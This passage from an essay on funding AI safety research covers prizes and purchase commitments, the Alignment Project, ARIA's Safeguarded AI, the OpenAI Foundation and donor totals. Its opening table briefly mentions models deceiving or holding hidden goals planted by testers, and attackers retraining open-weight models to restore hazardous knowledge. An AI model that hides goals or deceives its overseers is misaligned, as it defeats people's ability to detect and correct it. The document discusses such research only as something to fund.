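| Hazardous knowledge in open-weight models | A model that stays ignorant after a fixed amount of retraining | Attackers may retrain it for longer |
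| Deception by a model | A method that finds hidden goals planted by testers | Natural deception may look different |
| Safety arguments about far more capable AI | Nothing that experts agree on | Judges must rely on their own opinion |

Secure software is the most promising candidate. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites an American defence programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attack by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Writing formal proofs by hand takes too long for large systems, but AI may make it much faster.

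As an invented example for chips, a government could promise $2,000 for each of the first 50,000 tamper-resistant power meters that data centres install, provided the design survives six months of attack by hired experts. This would cost at most $100 million, and nothing if every design failed. The test has to be strict because if 20 teams submit bad designs and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second independent test cuts that to 18 per cent. Data centre operators should also pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues recommend this when a product is still far off, because a product can meet its specification and still be useless to the buyer.

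Prizes for conceptual work have to rely on expert judgement. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, invited proposals for getting an AI to accurately report the information it holds. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, mostly for 32 of them. The prizes went to promising ideas, none of which solved the problem. Grants suit conceptual work better because researchers can change direction when they discover they were asking the wrong question.

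Political incentives encourage funders to choose easy targets. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, and a politician may have left office before a commitment with a distant goal produces results. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some aimed at quick results and others at distant goals.

### How current programmes spend their money

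The main AI safety programmes mostly pay for effort.

| Programme | Money | Design | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with access to computing and advice | Over 60 projects funded |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A director funds teams working towards one technical goal and can cancel parts | Tools in development, first applications in cybersecurity |
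| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | More than $130 million in initial grants | Grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Too early to judge |

The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and AI companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, 101 reached the final stage and 60 received money. The funded teams include economists who study how to design rules for AI systems and physicists trying to make training more predictable. The institute promised another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. A one-off round can start many projects, but a researcher deciding whether to change fields needs to know that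 there will be money in three years.

Safeguarded AI is a programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It originally aimed to show that AI could control critical systems under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the required skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

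This was a sensible use of a director's discretion, because a fixed contract might have paid for something companies were about to produce themselves. But it wasted some effort, since ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the current call for applicants, in which teams use AI to build provably secure software in eight-week cycles and a separate team attacks the results. The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann, who now directs it, thinks timely international agreement on its original safety framework is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

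The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could soon spend far more than either. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising over $130 million in resilience grants. It expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, and eventually $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research combined. Much of the money in these larger sums will go to curing diseases rather than safety, and the foundation hasn't announced how it will divide the $25 billion.

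Other private donors are also quickly increasing their giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of donors, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its donations in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. The running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, an annual rate of about $350 million.

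### One dollar in several hundred

Funding from Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants totals roughly $600 million. Coefficient Giving and governments might bring the total to about $1 billion, though this is a guess and some grants may be counted twice. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Using the $1 billion estimate, that is about $725 for every dollar of outside safety funding.

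The ratio is only a rough guide. The companies' figure is mostly for buildings and equipment, which also support online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud services. The safety figure leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and includes some work on biosecurity and young people. A data centre costs billions, while a good alignment paper may need only a few salaries and a modest amount of computing. The gap therefore doesn't show that safety needs anything like $725 billion, though it suggests that moving even 0.1 per cent of the companies' investment to safety would raise outside funding by roughly 70 per cent.

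### When more money buys less safety

Funding can grow much faster than the number of people able to use it. If funding doubles while the number of capable researchers rises by a quarter, spending per researcher rises by 60 per cent. Some of the extra money buys useful computing power, but some only raises salaries as charities and AI companies compete for the same people. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and built a model to estimate how much the field could use well. The Alignment Project had 41 unsuccessful finalists, which suggests there was still some room for more grants, though reviewers may have found serious flaws in their proposals. Funders can also pay for training, or for air-cleaning equipment and secure software, which don't depend on the small supply of alignment researchers.

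Public or charitable money can also replace company spending. If a charity spends $10 million on making models follow instructions and companies respond by cutting $8 million from similar work, the charity has added only $2 million. Funders should therefore favour work that companies have little reason to do, such as tests that might delay a product or verification tools that would let governments limit it.

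Funding labelled as safety work may not speed up protective technology more than dangerous technology. Dalrymple expects frontier companies to use ARIA's open tools as difficult tasks for training their next models. He thinks this would be good for both ARIA and the companies, because the models would get better at proving software secure. But the training might also improve the models' general reasoning.

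Dependence on AI companies is harder to avoid. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so a regulation that reduced the company's value would also reduce what the foundation could give away. Researchers who hope for the foundation's grants may hesitate to recommend such a regulation, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet.

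Companies can still fund good research, particularly when outside experts choose the projects, as they did for the Alignment Project. Paying several years of a grant in advance would make it harder for a donor to punish researchers for an unwelcome finding. Research on whether to slow AI development and how to enforce a slowdown should rely on funding from governments and from donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies.
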